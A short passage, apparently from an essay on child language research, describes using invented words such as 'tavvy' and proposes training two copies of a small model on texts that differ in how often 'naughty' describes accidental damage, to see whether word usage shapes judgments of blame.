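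Invented words such as "tavvy" help because the researcher controls every example learners get. For real words, researchers could train two copies of a small model on texts that differ only in how often "naughty" describes accidental damage. If only the copy trained on many such descriptions gave answers that blamed people for accidents, its resemblance to young children would be evidence about how adults use the word around children. If both copies did so equally, researchers would have to look for the cause in the rest of the text or in how the model learns.
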